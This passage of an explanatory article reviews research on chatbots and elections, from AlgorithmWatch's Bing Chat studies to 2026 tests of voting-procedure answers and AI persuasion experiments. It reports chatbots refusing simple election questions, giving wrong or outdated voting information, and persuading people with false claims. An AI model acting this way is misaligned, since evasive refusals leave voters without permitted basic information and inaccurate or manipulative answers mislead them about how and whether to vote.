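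AlgorithmWatch credits its research with the improvement. That is plausible because the change followed its report to Microsoft. However, Microsoft had already said it was working on the system during the campaign. Google and OpenAI also received findings, but AlgorithmWatch saw no changes in their models.

But most of the improvement consists of refusals to answer. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics complained that evasive answers to simple questions made Bing Chat less useful. A year later AlgorithmWatch counted a high rate of blocking as progress. A refusal alone still leaves a voter without basic information such as the polling date, but the two positions are compatible if a chatbot that can't answer reliably sends people to a source that can, as AlgorithmWatch recommended.

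Marsh is the named author of the August article. Neither that article nor AlgorithmWatch's summary of the second study mentions Helming.

### Whether wrong answers change elections

The 2023 report had warned that invented scandals could cost candidates votes. Helming and Marsh were more cautious in their 2024 article "10 Questions about AI and elections". They called the hype about AI and elections "somewhat overblown" and wrote that there was very little evidence that manipulated content, AI-generated or not, had changed the outcome of an election. They argued that people have long-standing opinions and vote on matters such as the economy and security, and that treating voters as puppets of deepfakes or Russian bots underrates their ability to think for themselves.

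They said voters could not trust chatbots for correct election information, but added that the harm affects individual users more than entire voting populations.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that 50,000 people in a state with a million voters ask a chatbot about the election, and 30% of them get a wrong answer. That makes 15,000 misinformed people. Many of the errors will concern something that doesn't affect their choice, and many of the people will have made up their minds already. If one in fifty changes their vote, 300 votes move. Some of those changes cancel out, because one error hurts a party that another helps, and the net effect might be a few dozen votes. (All these figures are invented.)

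The result depends on errors pointing in different directions and on few people asking, and both could change. If many errors pointed in the same direction, such as a poll figure that repeatedly put one party below the 5% threshold, fewer would cancel out. AlgorithmWatch found in 2024 that chatbots often repeated their mistakes. Microsoft's usage data for 2024 showed only a few thousand queries over four days that were probably related to each state election, and some of those users may just have wanted the results. Use has grown since. For the United States in 2026, Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts it at 10% to 15% of Americans, while *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey figure of two in five.

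Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest defence of the sceptical view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They point out that campaigns spend billions on persuasion and achieve little. One analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. They argue that people also hear inaccurate things from friends and colleagues, and generally cope without changing their politics. A voter who reads one wrong answer from a chatbot will usually come across other information too. Their one reservation is that a chatbot could do more harm if it took up time that people would otherwise spend with better sources, though they note that nobody had yet shown this to happen.

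Much of that evidence is about advertising, and a conversation may work differently. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it in writing with an AI system or a human. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. This advantage seems to have come from how much the AI systems wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

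Two of the researchers' findings count against Simon and Altay's confidence in people's judgment. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the false claims were about as persuasive as the true ones. But among the people questioned again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is less reassuring for a conversation held the night before an election, because the effect would only have to last until people voted the next day.

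Still, these experiments differ from the situation Helming and Marsh described. The participants were volunteers in an online study, their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Bing Chat had no such instructions and made errors in various directions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that such conversations would be easy to reproduce outside a paid survey. Their results give good reason to worry about a campaign that uses chatbots to win votes, but they do not show that AI has decided an election, or that a voter who asks who is standing in Hesse will vote differently.

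The debate about persuasion leaves out some of the ways a chatbot can affect a vote. Loyal party supporters may ignore a false story about their candidate, but a wrong registration deadline can still stop them from voting. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. Her non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting procedures were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Of these answers, one in three from Claude was wrong or outdated, as were one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

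The 13.9% shows that the problem outlasted Bing Chat, but it can't be compared with the 31% of 2023, because it covers only voting procedures, in another country and under different rating rules. The dispute about methods also continued. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, included a response from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Much as Google had in 2024, Anthropic said that some safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.
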